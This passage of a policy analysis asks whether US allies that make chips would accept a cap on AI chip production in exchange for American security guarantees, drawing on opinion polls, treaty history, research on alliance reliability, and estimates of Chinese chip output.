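Cheap computing power would help the companies, universities and agencies that use AI, but not the chipmakers that lost sales. South Korea is a partial exception, because Samsung and SK Group both make AI memory and buy many accelerators. Tokyo Electron and ASML would gain very little. A government could auction its discounted chips to local users and pay the proceeds to the companies that lost business, but in the first example those companies would receive at most $3 billion a year.

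The chip producers would have some leverage to enforce this promise because they help make the accelerators it covers. If Washington withheld Taiwan's share, Taipei could delay shipments to American customers, though it would hesitate to do so while it relied on American weapons. It would have no comparable response if Washington broke a promise to defend it.

### The precedent of guaranteed nuclear fuel

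Governments have tried a similar exchange with nuclear power. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the leading exporters guarantee reactor fuel to states that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Many governments objected to surrendering what they saw as a right under the NPT, and few accepted. As of 2025, only the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan had signed civil nuclear agreements with Washington that bound them not to enrich or reprocess. The Emirates also obtained a clause entitling them to terms as good as any neighbour's. An ally that limited its chip output early would probably want the same protection.

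Later schemes dropped the condition that states renounce enrichment. The IAEA, for example, keeps a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill one large reactor, for states whose supply fails for political reasons. As of 2025, no state had drawn on it. Most countries could buy fuel from several competing suppliers, so they had little need for the guarantee. South Korea buys its fuel abroad without much trouble and still wants to enrich uranium, which suggests that a reliable supply does not fully replace control over production.

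A guarantee of AI access might attract more interest. The most advanced models come from a few companies, mostly American, and a cap would make the chips to run them scarcer. The June order also gave allies a recent example of losing access. But most states that considered the fuel offer had no enrichment industry to give up, while the chip producers would limit factories that already earn them a lot of money.

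Countries that join the cap could copy the IAEA's uranium bank by placing a reserve of computing power under an international body, which compliant allies could use if Washington cut them off. Because AI chips become outdated within a few years, while stored uranium keeps its value for decades, the reserve would have to be a working data centre that bought new chips every year. Washington would have to allow those purchases.

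## How far do people in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan trust US promises?

A promise of computing power, like a promise of weapons or troops, is worth little to an ally that doubts the US will keep it. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would also have to convince voters that the promise was worth the lost chip income. Polls differ on how many people would believe such a promise, partly because pollsters ask about it in different ways.

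### Taiwan

Taiwan's government-funded Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR) reported in October 2024 that 52.6% of respondents expected the United States to send troops if China attacked, according to Taiwan News. In INDSR's late August 2025 poll the figure was 51%, as Kafura, Jin and colleagues report in *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*. President Trump had returned to office and imposed tariffs on Taiwan between the two polls, but the difference in results is within the margin of error.

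Two polls in April 2026 found less confidence. Brookings' *How partisan is Taiwan's security debate?* reports one, and The Star's *Trump effect?* (2026) reports the other, by the Democracy Foundation in Taipei.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| INDSR, published October 2024 | Would the US send troops? | 52.6% yes |
| INDSR, 26–31 August 2025, 1,298 people | Would the US send troops if China invaded? | 51% yes |
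| Brookings, 16–22 April 2026, 1,195 people | Would the US come to Taiwan's aid? | 35% likely, 40% unlikely, 26% neutral |
| Democracy Foundation, April 2026 | Would the US send troops? | Under 25% yes, 57% no |

The fall may be smaller than it looks. About a quarter of the people in the Brookings survey gave a neutral answer, and 47% of the rest thought American help was likely, close to the INDSR figure. The Democracy Foundation's result is harder to reconcile with the others. The Star's description of the question mentions the risk of direct conflict with China, and if the question did too, that wording probably lowered the result. In 2024 only 40% of Taiwanese expected the US Navy to break a Chinese blockade if that could trigger a "direct conflict", and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans and Taiwanese Favor the Status Quo* suggests that the phrase made people more cautious.

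Some of the fall may be real. The United States was at war in the Middle East by April 2026, and supporters of every Taiwanese party told the Brookings researchers they worried that the war would affect US ability to help Taiwan.

A longer series comes from the American Portrait survey, in which Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, has asked since 2021, "Do you agree or disagree that the US is a credible country?" The share who find the US credible fell from about 45% in 2021 to 34% in January 2026, when 1,206 people answered by telephone, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

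Much of that fall seems to have come with Trump's return. In March 2025, 59.6% of respondents did not consider the United States trustworthy, nearly 10 points more than a year earlier (German Marshall Fund, *Taiwan's Growing Distrust of the United States*). Trump's general tariffs on Taiwan cannot explain that rise, because he announced them only in April. In the same survey of 1,249 people, 44% expected the United States to be less committed to Taiwan's security than under President Biden, and 10% expected it to be more committed (Taipei Times, 2025).

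Wen-Chin Wu, one of the survey's researchers, also found that the share of Taiwanese who expected American military help fell by about ten points after Trump's election, though it remained above half (APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*). INDSR's figures show no such drop. Confidence may have recovered by August 2025, or the two surveys may have covered different kinds of help.

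Views in Taiwan differ widely by party. In the Brookings survey, 67% of supporters of the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) thought the United States would help Taiwan. In the two main opposition parties, 63% of Kuomintang (KMT) supporters and 59% of Taiwan People's Party (TPP) supporters doubted it. Even among DPP supporters, fewer than half called the United States a trustworthy ally.

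INDSR commissioned another poll on 28–31 May 2026, two weeks after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. Nearly 80% of respondents did not think China had reduced its military pressure on Taiwan after the summit (Taipei Times, 2026). When asked how best to keep Taiwan safe, 44.9% chose strengthening its own defences, and more people chose goodwill towards Beijing than deeper cooperation with Washington (Zhang, in *More in Taiwan favour goodwill to Beijing over defence ties with US*). A single poll taken after the summit cannot show how far the meeting changed respondents' views.

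### South Korea

The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, has repeatedly asked South Koreans whether the United States would use nuclear weapons in response to a North Korean nuclear attack on their country. It also asks whether the United States would do so at the risk of its own security. Its *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026) is based on interviews with 1,000 people on 7–11 February.

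| Date | US would use nuclear weapons | US would do so at its own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three polls, November 2022 to April 2024 | 53–54% | 43–47% |
| March 2025 | 48.9% | 41.8% |
| February 2026 | 59.1% | 49.5% |

Confidence fell after Trump took office, then rose to its highest level in the series. In the March 2025 poll, 74.2% of respondents expected the American security commitment to weaken under him, according to an earlier Asan Institute brief. The Gyeongju summit of October 2025, at which Trump backed South Korean nuclear submarines, may have reassured some of them, though the poll does not test that explanation.

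People who doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons may still expect it to defend them in other ways. In a 2023 poll by the East Asia Institute in Seoul, 34% of South Koreans expected the United States to respond to a North Korean nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, 56% expected a conventional response, and about 10% expected none.

The war in Ukraine did not obviously turn South Koreans away from the United States. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion, 81.6% told Asan that the United States was the most important country for their security, the highest share since at least 2015. That share had fallen to 64% by February 2026, but 97.1% still thought the alliance would be necessary in future.

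### Japan

In early 2025 the Asahi Shimbun newspaper asked people by post whether the United States would really protect Japan in an emergency. Of 1,899 respondents, 15% thought it would and 77% did not, according to Asia Business Daily's *Asahi Reports*. Ryall reports a sample of 3,000, which may be the number of people sent the questionnaire. Just over 60% were sceptical in similar earlier polls, though the newspaper warned that the methods differed.

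Japanese academics found much more confidence when they asked a different question. Goroku, Iida and colleagues (2026), in *UTokyo ROLES Survey*, asked 2,146 people online on 9–12 February how likely the United States was to intervene militarily if China, Russia or North Korea attacked Japan. In each case a majority thought it likely. The team has run four surveys since August 2024 and describes trust in American intervention as "relatively stable". The surveys span Trump's return and his tariffs, so the wording of Asahi's question probably explains much of its bleak result. People can expect the United States to intervene and still doubt that it would "genuinely" protect Japan.

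The tariffs seem to have affected Japanese views of the relationship with the United States more than views of the US guarantee. Nearly 77% of 1,037 Japanese respondents viewed the tariffs negatively in August 2025, but 86% still considered the relationship important (Korea Economic Institute, 2026). Nearly half doubted that US extended deterrence was sufficient. In late 2025, approval of US ties was close to a record low in a government survey (South China Morning Post, *In Japan, public opinion turns against Trump's 'terrible, stupid' US*). In February 2026, more than half of Goroku and colleagues' respondents called the relationship good.

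### Fears of abandonment and entrapment

In June 2023, Sukin and Seo surveyed 1,199 people in Japan, 1,003 in South Korea, 810 in Taiwan, 1,029 in Australia and 1,242 in Indonesia to compare both fears. Respondents imagined a Chinese or North Korean nuclear attack on their own country, then said whether they thought the United States would probably retaliate with nuclear weapons and whether they would approve.

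Majorities everywhere except Japan expected retaliation. In South Korea and Taiwan, fewer people approved of it than expected it, and only 42% of Taiwanese approved. Sukin and Seo take this as evidence that people there fear entrapment. In Japan, 60% approved of retaliation against North Korea but fewer expected it, which suggests a fear of abandonment.

The totals don't show exactly how many people expected a response they did not want. In Australia, 61% expected retaliation and 49% approved, so that share could be anywhere from 12% to 51%. Some of these people may have objected to nuclear weapons on moral grounds without fearing that Washington would act recklessly.

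Sukin and Seo also asked which changes in American policy people would support.

| Should the United States… | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate more with your government about planning for nuclear threats? | 58% | 61% | 48% |
| Set safeguards that limit its use of nuclear weapons? | 43% | 40% | 28% |
| Declare that it will use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack? | 49% | 45% | 36% |
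| Reduce its nuclear arsenal? | 27% | 22% | 31% |
| Reduce its military presence in Asia? | 23% | 18% | 11% |

Closer consultation was the most popular change in all three places, and few people wanted American forces to leave. Washington could therefore offer consultation and steady troop numbers without much public resistance. Although Sukin and Seo call their work a survey experiment, these results come from direct questions rather than comparisons between randomly assigned groups. They show which policies people liked in 2023, but not whether adopting any of them would increase trust in the United States.

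### What South Koreans would pay for security

Support for a South Korean nuclear weapon reached a record 80% in Asan's February 2026 poll. Other pollsters have found less support. A Gallup poll of 1,001 people that August found 65%, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). The two polls differ in more than their dates, so the gap does not prove that support fell. Among Gallup's respondents who saw no risk of North Korea starting a war, 58% still supported nuclear armament.

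Trust in the US nuclear umbrella and support for a South Korean bomb both rose between Asan's 2025 and 2026 polls, so a better guarantee may do little to reduce public demand for the bomb. The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea's nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning* describes a survey that offers some evidence to the contrary. Support fell from 69.6% in 2022 to 58.5% after the Washington Declaration of 2023, but it rose again the next year.

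Support for a South Korean bomb also depends on the consequences. It fell from 80% to 63% when Asan mentioned possible international sanctions, to 54.1% when it mentioned nuclear facilities and tests inside South Korea, and to 52.2% when it mentioned a possible withdrawal of American troops. In a separate Seoul National University survey of 1,785 people, only 37% would support the bomb if the sanctions were permanent.

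In the same Asan poll, 60.4% of South Koreans wanted US tactical nuclear weapons back in the country, but only 45.9% did if South Korea had to pay more towards its defence. This suggests that a government planning to exchange chip income for protection could lose public support, since a cap would probably cost far more than those payments.

### Why trust is hard to turn into consent

A poll percentage cannot be used as q, the chance that a promise holds, in the earlier acceptance rule. If every voter in Taiwan put the chance of American help at 45%, none would call it likely, and a pollster would report 0% confidence. Wording affects the answers to other questions too. In Japan, 17% of respondents identified the United States as a security threat in the Korea Economic Institute's survey, while about half did so when Goroku and colleagues asked respondents to rate each country in turn.

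Doubt about American help could also make voters either more or less willing to accept a treaty. Suppose one Taiwanese voter sees a 35% chance that the United States would fight, and another sees a 90% chance. A treaty that made help certain would be worth far more to the first voter, who might accept a larger economic loss to get it. But that voter may think Washington breaks its word, and would then distrust the treaty too. Brookings suggests that distrust could make opposition supporters more open to dealing with China. Distrust may also have little effect on whether people would resist an invasion themselves. In January 2026, 58.7% of Taiwanese said they would resist without American forces and 56.5% said they would with them, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nearly 60% would 'resist' Chinese invasion without U.S. help* (2026).

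Leaders do not have to follow public opinion either. A majority has supported a South Korean bomb in every Asan poll since 2010, yet every government has stayed in the NPT. Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* finds that South Korean foreign policy elites do not favour building one, mainly because they worry about sanctions and damage to the country's reputation, but 51% of the opponents would change their minds if the American commitment failed, for example through a troop withdrawal. By contrast, Sukin and Seo found that people who had worked in law, politics or security were more likely than other South Koreans to want the bomb. Their group was much broader than foreign policy specialists, which may explain the difference.

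### Would voters accept a cap?

None of these polls covered a limit on chip production. The closest evidence is about the silicon shield and the move of production to the United States. In 2023, 44.6% of Taiwanese agreed that the island's chip industry could prompt Washington to send forces, while 47.9% did not (Taipei Times, 2023). A newspaper poll in September 2025 found that 50% were concerned about TSMC becoming American (Dataconomy, 2025).

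Wu found people in Taiwan sharply divided over whether TSMC's American plants make the island safer or less safe. A cap on AI chip production would not move factories abroad, but opponents could still argue that Taiwan was giving up an industry that protects it.

Voters could easily see the economic loss in TSMC's sales and share price, but many of them doubt the US promise they would get in return. Taiwan's president would also need votes from the KMT or TPP, which together control the legislature and whose supporters doubt the promise most. The two parties held up President Lai Ching-te's proposed $40 billion special defence budget for months, even though it would buy weapons for Taiwan, before the legislature approved a $25 billion version in May 2026.

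An explicit guarantee would still be popular in Taiwan. In a 2025 INDSR survey, 76% of Taiwanese wanted the United States to commit to defending the island. Only 38% of Americans supported such a commitment in a parallel survey, so it might be harder for Washington to offer than for Taipei to accept.

How the government explained the cap's origin would also matter. In January 2026, 53.5% of Taiwanese supported raising defence spending to 3% of GDP and 31.1% opposed it. When the question described an increase "in response to a US request", support fell to 49.7% and opposition rose to 40%, cutting the lead from 22 points to 10. A government could try to avoid that loss of support by presenting a chip cap as its own policy, but it would then struggle to tell voters that they were getting American protection in return.

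## Why give up lasting industrial capacity for a promise that can be withdrawn?

An ally could trust the current American president and still refuse to cap its AI chip production. The ally would start limiting its industry as soon as it signed, but it might need American protection only years later, under another president. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have reason to break its promise and nothing can stop it.

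### How the ally's bargaining power falls

When the ally signs, its chip industry is growing and Washington badly wants its consent. The ally then cancels planned factories, some of its engineers find other work, and its suppliers shrink. A few years later it can no longer expand production quickly, so a threat to leave the cap would worry Washington less. Washington could then delay weapons deliveries, withdraw troops or demand new concessions, and the ally would have less to threaten in return. An ally that foresees this will demand much more at the start or refuse to sign.

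In a hypothetical example, Washington looks five years ahead when valuing an ally's membership, and each year of unlimited production by that ally would cost Washington $20 billion. At first the ally could expand within a year, so if it left it would produce extra chips for four years, and Washington would pay up to $80 billion to prevent that. Once expansion takes four years, the ally would produce extra chips for only one year, and Washington would pay at most $20 billion to keep it from leaving.

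The problem is milder for Taiwan and South Korea if the cap limits only growth. Their existing plants would keep running, and their threat to stop shipments would hurt more when chips were scarce. The Netherlands and Japan would lose more leverage, because refusing to sell new machines matters little to customers who are not allowed to expand.

### The treaty that ended in 1980

The 1954 defence treaty between Washington and Taipei had no expiry date, but Article 10 let either side end it with one year's notice, according to the text published by the USC US-China Institute.

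Beijing would normalize relations with the United States only if Washington ended that treaty, withdrew its forces from Taiwan and recognized the People's Republic as China's only legitimate government. Washington spent nearly six years trying to soften these terms and get a firm assurance that China would not attack the island, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The China Decision and the Future of Taiwan*. President Carter accepted all three conditions on 15 December 1978, about three months after Taipei had renewed its promise not to build nuclear weapons.

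Washington told Taipei, in a message published by the State Department, that other agreements would stay in force for the time being but that the defence treaty was inconsistent with recognising Beijing. It gave notice on 1 January 1979 that it would end the treaty, and promised to remove its remaining troops within four months. It also suspended new arms sales for a year. Carter told reporters, in remarks published by The American Presidency Project, that one of the most debated issues had been whether to end the treaty at once or give a year's notice. Beijing had agreed to the notice. Two days after Carter's announcement, Taiwan's premier announced a larger defence budget and faster development of major weapons, according to Time's *Its mood as the shock wears off*.

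Senator Barry Goldwater had argued since 1977 that a president could not end a treaty without the Senate or Congress. He and other members of Congress sued. A district court agreed that the Senate had to take part, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Goldwater v. Carter*, but an appeals court sided with Carter. On 13 December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty ended, the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case.

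Six justices supported dismissal but did not agree on why. Four, led by William Rehnquist, considered it a political question for the president and Congress to settle. Lewis Powell thought a court could decide such a case, but only after Congress had formally opposed the president, which it had not done. Thurgood Marshall gave no reasons. Two other justices wanted a full hearing, and William Brennan would have ruled for Carter because the Constitution lets the president alone decide which governments to recognise.

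The Court therefore never ruled on whether a president may end a defence treaty alone, but Carter ended this one alone. The Senate had approved it in 1955 but had no say in ending it. The United States also followed the treaty's terms throughout, so an ally cannot rely on US compliance with a treaty if the treaty itself allows an easy exit.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, along with a larger number of short-range weapons that Russia removed by May 1992. In January 1994 the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed on how to remove the rest. Within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would supply reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States would help pay for the work.

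In Budapest that December, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also agreed to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. Ukraine joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, and the last warheads left the country in June 1996.

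Russia broke its promise in the Budapest Memorandum when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, and American and British ministers attended, but Russia's did not. Washington imposed sanctions and, after 2022, sent large quantities of weapons, but it did not fight. The memorandum did not require it to, because American negotiators had deliberately offered "assurances" instead of guarantees, and those assurances were too weak to protect Ukraine.

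How much Ukraine gave up is still disputed. Moscow held the launch codes, so Ukraine could not simply have fired the missiles. It also lacked plants to make new weapons material, and the warheads needed regular maintenance that Russian facilities provided. Many of the missiles were designed to reach the United States, which made them awkward to use against nearby targets in Russia.

But Ukraine had physical control of the weapons and a large missile industry. Its engineers might eventually have bypassed the codes or reused the warhead material, provided that Russia did not attack first and Western governments did not isolate the country. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep the weapons because no Western state would guarantee its security. If the sceptics are right, Ukraine had no working deterrent to surrender, but it gave up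 a bargaining chip and the option to develop a deterrent at great expense.

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have far more control over their chip industries than Ukraine had over the Soviet warheads on its territory, so they would be giving up something they can certainly use. They would also keep most of their chip industries. Ukraine received its reactor fuel and sent the warheads to Russia roughly on schedule because each side could see what the other had delivered. Nobody could similarly check Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders until Russia broke it.

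### How much of the industry could an ally recover?

Ukraine could not get its warheads back, but a country that left a chip cap could start expanding production again. How soon its output recovered would depend on what it had lost.

Production can recover fastest when the machines have only been left idle. Renesas restarted a Japanese chip plant within a month of a fire in March 2021 and regained its earlier output in about three months. Samsung's Texas plant took about six weeks to return to near-normal production after a winter storm cut its power in February 2021. Both companies still had their staff, suppliers and customers, so a plant that had been idle for years would take longer. An advanced chip also takes about three months to make, which delays the first sales.

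Cancelled fabs take years to replace. TSMC began building its first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2022 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its first Arizona plant took about three and a half years. After a long cap, new plants might also have to wait for machines, because ASML and its suppliers would have cut capacity when orders fell.

Engineers are harder to replace than buildings. Japan founded Rapidus in 2022 to return to making the most advanced logic chips, years after it had stopped competing in them. Rapidus sent more than a hundred engineers to IBM in New York to learn the process. Even with heavy subsidies and a foreign partner willing to teach, it aimed for mass production only in 2027, five years after its founding.

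Process learning is the knowledge gained by making chips, such as which small adjustments reduce defects. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found that the cost of making memory chips fell by about 20% on average each time a company doubled its total past output. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) estimated that an aircraft maker lost nearly 40% of its accumulated production experience each year. Chipmakers may forget more slowly because they record their processes in more detail.

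A cap that only limited growth would idle few machines and let engineers keep practising. Suppose a company had already made five times the annual output allowed by the cap. After ten years at the capped level, its total would reach 15 times that amount, compared with 36 times if output had grown by 20% a year. At Irwin and Klenow's rate, its costs would be about a third higher than without the cap. Only competitors outside the cap would avoid this setback.

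Under the 1954 defense treaty, Taiwan got a year's warning that the US commitment would end. A year would be long enough for an ally to restart idle machines but much too short to build a fab. Even if the ally recovered quickly, it would not get back the income it had lost by limiting production.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make a promise believable. It can tie its hands by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking its word, for instance by promising publicly so that voters would punish it for backing out. Or it can sink costs by spending what it cannot recover, for instance on building a base. Sunk costs show that the government cares, because a bluffing government would be less willing to spend. But once the money is spent, it gives the government no further reason to keep its promise.

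Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) tested both methods in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*. They treated a formal alliance with a nuclear power as "tying hands" and the stationing of that power's nuclear weapons on an ally's territory as "sinking costs". They identified 23 publicly known foreign deployments and compared how often host countries and other countries were attacked. Countries allied with nuclear powers were attacked significantly less often, but hosting the weapons was not associated with any measurable further reduction. In a summary of the research, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, they conclude that words are as effective as actions.

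Governments may station nuclear weapons mainly with the allies most likely to be attacked, which would make the deployments look less effective than they are. The study also measures only what deters attackers, and reassuring an ally may take more than deterring an attacker. Still, the study suggests that a treaty would be worth more to Taiwan than a visible deployment of nuclear weapons.

A treaty constrains a government most during a crisis, when breaking it would mean publicly deserting an ally under attack. It does less to stop a president from giving notice of withdrawal in peacetime, as Carter did with Taiwan. A chip cap would last for years, so an ally would have to worry about both desertion in a crisis and withdrawal in peacetime.

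Some costs fit neither of Fearon's categories neatly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes that policymakers rarely explain their actions as sinking costs, and discusses how to treat fixed costs that a government has committed to paying in future. The yearly expense of a garrison is one such cost. A president who withdrew the troops would save that money, so the garrison commits the US less firmly than it appears to.

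### How often do allies keep their promises?

Estimates of how often allies honour their commitments in war range from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on the period and what counts. The table gives the more recent estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues, several kinds of pact | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, several kinds of pact | 1816–2003 | 50% |
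| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues, alliances that a war invoked | About 200 years | About two-thirds |

The lower figures come from *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018), in which Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the earlier data past 1945. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, which gives the two-thirds estimate, also finds lower reliability after 1945. It attributes the fall among multilateral alliances to a few closely related cases. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) reports that two studies from the 1980s put the rate at only 27% and 23%. Those studies counted whether allies joined a war, although some treaties promise only to consult or to stay neutral.

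Storm found five cases in the Berkemeier and Fuhrmann data in which the United States owed an ally help between 1945 and 2003. The data record all five as violations. Two come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, when the United States had commitments to both sides. One is Pakistan's 1971 war with India, and the other two are the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958.

In 1958, China shelled islands that Taipei held near the mainland. Washington sent Taiwan howitzers and air-to-air missiles, escorted its supply boats and prepared to use nuclear weapons. China failed to take the islands. The data still count this as a broken promise, because an ally is counted as keeping its promise only if it joins the war, by sending at least 1,000 troops or losing 100 in battle. Taiwan would presumably regard the same outcome today as a success.

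The alliances that get tested in war are also an unusual group. Storm calculates that only 19% of alliances active after 1945 were tested in this data, compared with 53% in the earlier period. Suppose 90 of 100 alliances are firm, but attackers are good at spotting the weak ones, so they attack one ally with a firm alliance and five with weak ones. The data would then show that allies keep their promises 17% of the time, although 90% of the alliances were reliable.

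Nieman and Gibler find that allies are more likely to break their commitments in riskier environments. That is discouraging for Taiwan and South Korea, which need protection because their surroundings are dangerous.

These percentages cover only alliances that still existed when war began, so none of them can serve as q, the earlier acceptance rule's term for the chance that a promise holds. A treaty can also end in peacetime, as the 1954 treaty did. To find q, an ally has to multiply the chance that the treaty lasts until an attack by the chance that Washington then honours it. If those chances are 80% and 75%, q is 60%.

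### Could a better contract solve the problem?

**Exchange in stages.** The ally could tighten its limit a little each time Washington delivered something. If it gave up $100 billion of income before the first delivery, it would risk all of it. In ten equal steps, it would risk $10 billion at a time, or nothing if Washington delivered first at each step. Scher and colleagues also propose introducing their agreement in stages, which would make the exchange easier to arrange. Staging should work for missiles, submarine fuel or computing power, as it did for Ukraine's reactor fuel, but not for a promise to fight, which Washington cannot deliver in parts.

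A neutral institution could hold American money in escrow and pay it to the ally if Washington withdrew its protection. If rebuilding chip capacity took three years and the cap cost the ally $30 billion a year, the fund would need about $90 billion. This would discourage withdrawal, because Washington would lose the money only if it withdrew. The fund should be outside the United States so that a president could not freeze it. It would replace lost income but not the protection itself, and someone would have to judge whether a smaller garrison or a late shipment counted as withdrawal.

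Washington could send troops and equipment before the ally limited chip production. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, argue that lasting deployments on an ally's territory make a commitment more credible, while forces based nearby leave more doubt about whether they would intervene. The number of troops matters too. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) attributes North Korea's decision not to attack in 1949 to the substantial American force then in South Korea. The small force that remained in 1950 failed to deter an invasion.

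A large US deployment to Taiwan might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, show that allies can avoid provoking a shared enemy by offering it concessions, but only if the new alliance has limited power or takes effect slowly. But Taipei would want a strong force to arrive before it gave anything up. The United States could also withdraw troops faster than an ally could rebuild its chip industry, though weapons that the ally owns are harder to take back.

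Senate approval of Taiwan's defense treaty did not protect it in 1979, so an ally should also ask for a law limiting the president's power to end the treaty. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the support of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law would answer Powell's objection that Congress had not taken a position, though judges who agreed with Rehnquist might still refuse to decide the case. The law could not force a president to defend the ally, and a later Congress could repeal it.

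The ally could keep a legal right to leave the cap and resume production if American protection lapsed. This would give Washington a strong reason to keep its promise, and the ally would not have to rely on American courts or a neutral fund. But the right would be of little use unless the ally could act on it quickly, so the ally would want to keep spare machines, half-built fabs and trained staff. The cap that Scher and colleagues propose is meant partly to prevent such spare capacity.

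The risk also grows with the number of countries that hold the right. If each of the four allies had a 5% chance of using it in any year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one did so within ten years would be 87%. At 1% a year it would still be 33%. In practice the decisions would be connected, because a president who abandoned Taiwan would also alarm South Korea and Japan. Several producers might then leave together, just when tension was highest.

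If the right applied only when Washington formally ended a treaty, the ally would have no remedy for delayed weapons deliveries or troop withdrawals. If it covered any weakening of American support, an ally that regretted the cap could easily find an excuse to leave. A four-year notice period for ending the treaty would help, because the ally could start building fabs when notice arrived and begin production when its protection ended. But other members would see the construction and might start building too.

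The published proposals would penalize an ally for leaving, even if it left because Washington had broken its promise. Under MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, only parties could own or operate AI chips or chip-making capacity whose unsupervised use might lead to superintelligence, so the other members would have to deny chips to the ally that left. An exception for abandoned allies would reassure Taiwan, but every other government would have to plan for Taiwan using it.

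## Would security promises to US allies keep China out of a cap?

China already makes AI accelerators and plans to make many more, so a worldwide cap needs its consent too. If China never joined, it could undermine the cap as badly as an ally that left. But Beijing objects most to the promises Taiwan would value most, a defence commitment and weapons.

### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured as the equivalent number of H100s, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would produce just under 4% as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimated 4% for 2026, although it assumed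 that Huawei would make two million chips.

Some counts look much higher. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings as homegrown computing push gains* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will reach 5 million in 2026. That figure includes companies besides Huawei, may include imports, and counts weak and strong chips equally.

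Memory is the main limit on Chinese output. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported that no Chinese company could yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. It thinks only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use Chinese-made HBM and half of the total will use slower memory.

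Processors are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that China could make tens of millions of Huawei processor dies a year if it used all its advanced production lines for them. Chinese chipmakers also plan to raise advanced wafer output from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

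### What China could add outside a cap

The table compares Epoch's estimates for Huawei with Nvidia's output, first without a cap and then with Nvidia held at its 2026 level. The last column is calculated from Epoch's figures.

| Year and assumption | Huawei's output, in H100 equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output without a cap | Share of Nvidia's output if capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.88 million | 4% | 4% |
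| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only | About 1 million | 1% | 4% |
| 2028, with smuggled memory on a huge scale | 11 million | 11% | 48% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | No estimate | 52–78% |

A cap without China might therefore work until about 2028. By 2030, in the optimistic case, Huawei and Nvidia together would be making 47% to 72% more computing power than in 2026, even if every member kept to its limit. Much of the new production would be in China, the one country inspectors could not visit.

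The third row shows how much depends on South Korea, though Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. If a cap left SK Hynix and Samsung with spare memory capacity, some of their output could end up in Chinese accelerators unless Seoul policed exports closely.

A cap could also speed up Chinese production by making other chips scarce. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reported that shares in China's AI chip suppliers had surged because investors expected tighter American controls to push Chinese developers towards domestic chips. Under a cap, buyers in other countries might turn to Huawei too.

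### The promise to Taipei and the promise to Beijing

Washington has made conflicting promises about Taiwan before. In a communiqué with Beijing on 17 August 1982, it said that it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to the island, that its sales would not exceed the quantity or quality of recent years, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. This was hard to reconcile with the Six Assurances that Ronald Reagan had given Taipei the month before. Reagan also wrote a secret memorandum making any reduction depend on China's commitment to a peaceful solution.

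American sales have since grown far beyond what the communiqué seems to allow. George H. W. Bush approved 150 F-16s in 1992, and the package of December 2025 was worth more than $11 billion. American officials can answer that China's growing military threat justifies the sales under the condition in Reagan's memorandum. Beijing never accepted that condition and treats the sales as a broken promise. Offering Taipei a new arms package in return for a chip cap would add to that grievance while Washington was asking Beijing to trust it on another agreement.

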